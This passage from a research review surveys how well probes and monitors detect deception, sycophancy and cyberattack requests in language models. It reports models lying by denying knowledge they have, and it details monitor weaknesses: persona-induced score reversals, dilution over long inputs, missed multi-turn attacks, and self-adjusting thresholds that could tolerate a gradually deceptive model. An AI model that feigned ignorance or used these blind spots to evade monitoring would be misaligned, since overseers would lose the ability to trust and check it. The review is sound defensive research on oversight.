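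Von Klinski and colleagues tested a second probe by the Apollo team, trained on scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Its AUROC was 0.941 when true and false answers came from different prompts, but 0.819 when both appeared under the same persona prompt. This drop was smaller than that of the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, which fell below chance.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of lies, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold was set on Alpaca.

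In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly in other circumstances. The benchmark's probe, at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, its AUROC was 0.936, but it still flagged none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold. It usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but both scored below the threshold.

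Even the good ranking may have little to do with lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916.

Some of the probes' apparent failures on the benchmark may also be errors in its labels. In a related dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions, Cooney checked the labels with a language model, whose classifications differed from 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

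Bajwa and Poesio applied the same procedure to three behaviours. The table gives the best AUROC among five probes.

| Behaviour | Training data | Similar test data | New test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 306 true facts, each after an honest and a deceptive system prompt | 1.000 | 0.992 on identical replies in honest and deceptive scenarios; 0.706 on honest and deceptive replies in the same scenario |
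| High stakes | Generated requests, 1,500 per class | 0.996 | 0.774 on real conversations with several turns |
| Sycophancy | Replies to a professor who states a belief | 0.976 | 0.879 on the same format with arithmetic |

The two deception results differ for much the same reason as the results of von Klinski and colleagues. In the first test, as in the training data, only the context distinguishes honesty from deception. In the second, the context is the same, so the probe has to detect deception from the reply. A monitor for a model with a fixed persona has to do the same.

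Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their scores are lower than those of earlier studies because their model is smaller, but this probably explains only part of the gap. On the real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755, while the original study by McKenzie and colleagues reported about 0.96 with a 70B model. When McKenzie and colleagues measured the effect of model size directly, their probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B one, a much smaller difference.

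### Persona coordinates

Personas can cause errors in probes, but *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, by Prasad Mahadik and Adrians Skapars, tries to use them to improve probes. Mahadik and Skapars restrict a probe to the directions in which deceptive and honest characters differ, to keep it from picking up accidental features of its training data.

The main model was Llama 3.2 3B. For deception, the model played eight characters who mislead by leaving things out, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Under two versions of its prompt, each character answered ten questions, such as whether to mention serious risks missing from a favourable summary. For sycophancy, five characters such as a flatterer and five such as a critic answered 12 questions. Both sets also included a default assistant as a reference point.

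For each persona $p$, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 14 over its answers to get a vector $v_p$, and subtracted the mean of all the persona vectors. They then found the principal components $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$ of these vectors. The first component cleanly separated harmful from harmless characters. A new response with average activation $z$ has the coordinates

$$(u_1^\top z,\; u_2^\top z,\; u_3^\top z).$$

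A logistic probe trained on these three numbers is still a linear probe, with a direction of the form $a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + a_3u_3$. Training sets only the three weights and a constant, so the probe is far less able to fit accidental features.

Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on each of five deception and five sycophancy datasets and tested them on the others. Using the persona coordinates improved most transfers between datasets. The largest gains came where the ordinary probe had transferred badly, while a few transfers that were already strong got worse. Some probes also did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, presumably because restricting them to the persona coordinates removed useful information. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and the gains among them were mostly in transfers between the groups. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters into a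 single set of coordinates also helped many probes transfer between the two behaviours.

The coordinates also gave useful detectors without labelled training examples. Both the first component and the difference between the average harmful persona and the average harmless one ranked responses better than chance on many of the datasets.

Restricting a probe to a few dimensions might improve transfer whichever dimensions are chosen, so the researchers compared persona coordinates with two controls, random directions and the principal components of the training dataset. In the separate deception and sycophancy tests, the random control had only one dimension. Where the persona probe used three, some of its advantage could come from the extra two.

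The test sets were also small, ranging from 22 to 201 examples. With 22 examples split equally between the two classes, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1, so many of the individual improvements could be noise. The results on Llama 3 8B were broadly similar, but the researchers treat them as secondary because they developed the personas on the smaller model.

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, with mixed results. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the top three persona components had an average transfer AUROC of 0.639, worse than the ordinary probe's 0.732. The simple difference between deceptive and honest personas did better, at 0.832, but on the denials of knowledge it scored only 0.148 at layer 20 and 0.593 at layer 40. A likely reason is that none of the original deceptive personas lied by pretending not to know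 something.

They therefore added ten characters, four of whom deny knowledge they have. This raised the average transfer to 0.916. The new direction also beat the ordinary probe by 0.094 on Mistral Small 3.1 and by 0.175 on Gemma 3 27B, but did worse by 0.106 on Qwen2.5 72B. At first, Qwen often failed to stay in character. It stayed in character much more reliably after the researchers changed the prompts, but the new direction still transferred worse than the ordinary probe.

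The gain on Llama may not come from the extra characters. When the researchers instead added random characters to random groups of characters, about one in six groups showed as large an increase in average AUROC. The new characters also introduced a confusion between lying and wording. A direction built only from them flagged 88% of the lies about knowledge, but also 95% of the honest denials. Among replies with identical wording, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of about 0.72 on Llama, no better than the best random directions.

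Neither study kept the persona fixed and compared true with false replies, which is the test a role-play monitor most needs. The coordinates come from characters who mislead on purpose, such as a spin doctor. A sincere flat-earther also says false things but may not resemble those characters.

### Monitors in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a company prepared probes for real use. The probes screen user input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini.

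The researchers set the threshold partly by deciding how much each kind of error mattered. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They trained most probes on short inputs and multi-turn conversations, and also tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

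| Classifier | Long benign inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Benign security conversations flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
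| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The first two rows show how pooling can cause errors on long inputs. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum inflates the scores of longer texts, because they have more chances for a high token score. If benign token scores were independent standard normal values, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. The longer input's score would therefore average more than two standard deviations higher, even if the direction and the token scores behaved as before.

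Training on long inputs solved most of this problem but required 22 times the resources. Pooling over short windows worked nearly as well without long training data. Attacks that developed over several turns remained hard to detect, even though the training data included such conversations.

Kramár and colleagues report nine error rates, but none measures the effect of a persona or an unusual system prompt. Their long inputs are mostly computer code, so the results don't show what happens when a model gradually adopts a role. The probes are also meant to detect harmful requests rather than lies.

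Production monitors can limit the damage from uncertain scores with a cascade. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The monitor accepted inputs below the lower one, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. (Mahadik and Skapars also describe cascades as the usual way for developers to avoid false alarms, citing a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.)

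### Comparing the remedies

The possible remedies address different failures:

| Remedy | Offset | Classes closer together | Inversion | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Labelled examples that separate the concept from its usual companions |
| A threshold for each context | Yes | No | No | Benign examples from that context |
| A costlier check for unusual personas | Yes | Yes | Yes | A reliable measure of the persona |
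| A costlier check for uncertain scores | Partly | Partly | No | Scores that still fall in the uncertain range |

**Varied training** helps mainly when it breaks a specific misleading pattern. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by adding questions with instructions to answer wrongly. General variety has helped less reliably. Cooney trained the Apollo probe on the wider range of instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, who had found that the choice of pair matters more than any other. The probe's median balanced accuracy across models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest responses that the probe labels correctly. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Al Zami and colleagues likewise found that a persona direction from 150 varied questions had a lower average AUROC (0.881)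 than one from the best single group of questions (0.911).

More realistic training examples helped more. Al Zami and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on lies and honest answers that Llama itself had produced, and its average AUROC on Liars' Bench was 0.100 higher than that of a probe trained on instruction pairs. Pairing true and false replies to the same prompt also helps. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, one probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.901 under shared persona prompts, almost the same as when the prompts differed. But it scored only 0.032 on their compliance test, so the paired data had not removed every misleading pattern.

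**Recalibration** takes much less work, because the developer only has to score benign examples again and move the threshold. In the first nine tests by Shire and Kim, which covered seven model updates, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored benign prompts. This check caught 91.8% of cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 1.9%.

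A developer could do the same for a known persona, such as a company's customer-service character, by placing stored benign prompts under its system prompt. This would not work for a role that develops during a conversation. Each context also needs enough benign examples. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ independent benign scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^n$. That chance falls below 5% at $n = 59$, the minimum that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives for a 5% false-alarm rate. For a 1% rate, the same calculation gives 299 examples.

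A threshold that adjusts to recent traffic removes the need to define contexts in advance, but it can also adjust to the problem it should detect. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that a monitor that tolerates slow, harmless drift will also tolerate a slow fault, while its alarm rate stays exactly on target. One such fault could be a model gradually becoming deceptive over many conversations.

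A new threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks lies and honest answers poorly. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, balanced accuracy changed by at most a few hundredths. With false alarms set at 1% of each dataset's honest answers, their widened persona direction detected 47% of the lies on Llama, compared with 32% for the ordinary probe.

**Measuring the persona separately** could help decide when to distrust the probe. A monitor could send every conversation far from the Assistant on the Assistant Axis to a more resource-intensive check, whatever the probe's score. If such conversations made up 5% of traffic, this would add at most 5 percentage points to the share of cases checked. Unlike recalibration, it could catch harmful cases after the probe's ranking has reversed, although distance along the axis doesn't show whether a reversal has happened.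 It would miss a persona that stayed close to the Assistant but held false beliefs, and none of these studies has tested the approach.

**Combining a probe with other checks** reduces the effect of an offset but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with thresholds of 1.5 and 3.5, suppose the second check is always right. Without an offset, 6.7% of benign cases need that check, and 6.7% of harmful ones score too low to reach it. If all scores rise by 1, 30% of benign cases need the second check, so the offset mainly adds work. If all scores fall by 1, the monitor misses 31% of harmful cases because they never reach the second check. That is half as many as with the single threshold.

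A text monitor that reads every response would avoid this, but it has its own weaknesses. Cooney used a language model to read the reasoning and replies of models trained to hide a belief. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.82, against 0.65 for the best probe. The comparison favoured the text monitor because Cooney kept only examples where the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the text monitor scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84.

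Language-model judges and probes also suit different lies. A judge that knows astronomy can recognise a Ptolemaic astronomer's error from the text, whatever persona the monitored model has adopted. But it can't tell from "I do not know" whether the speaker knows the answer, and the language-model judge in Liars' Bench failed on those lies. A probe could add the most on such lies, but it would have to detect the hidden knowledge and not just the wording of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. Among identically worded denials, it separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, but only 0.602 on Qwen and 0.585 on Gemma.
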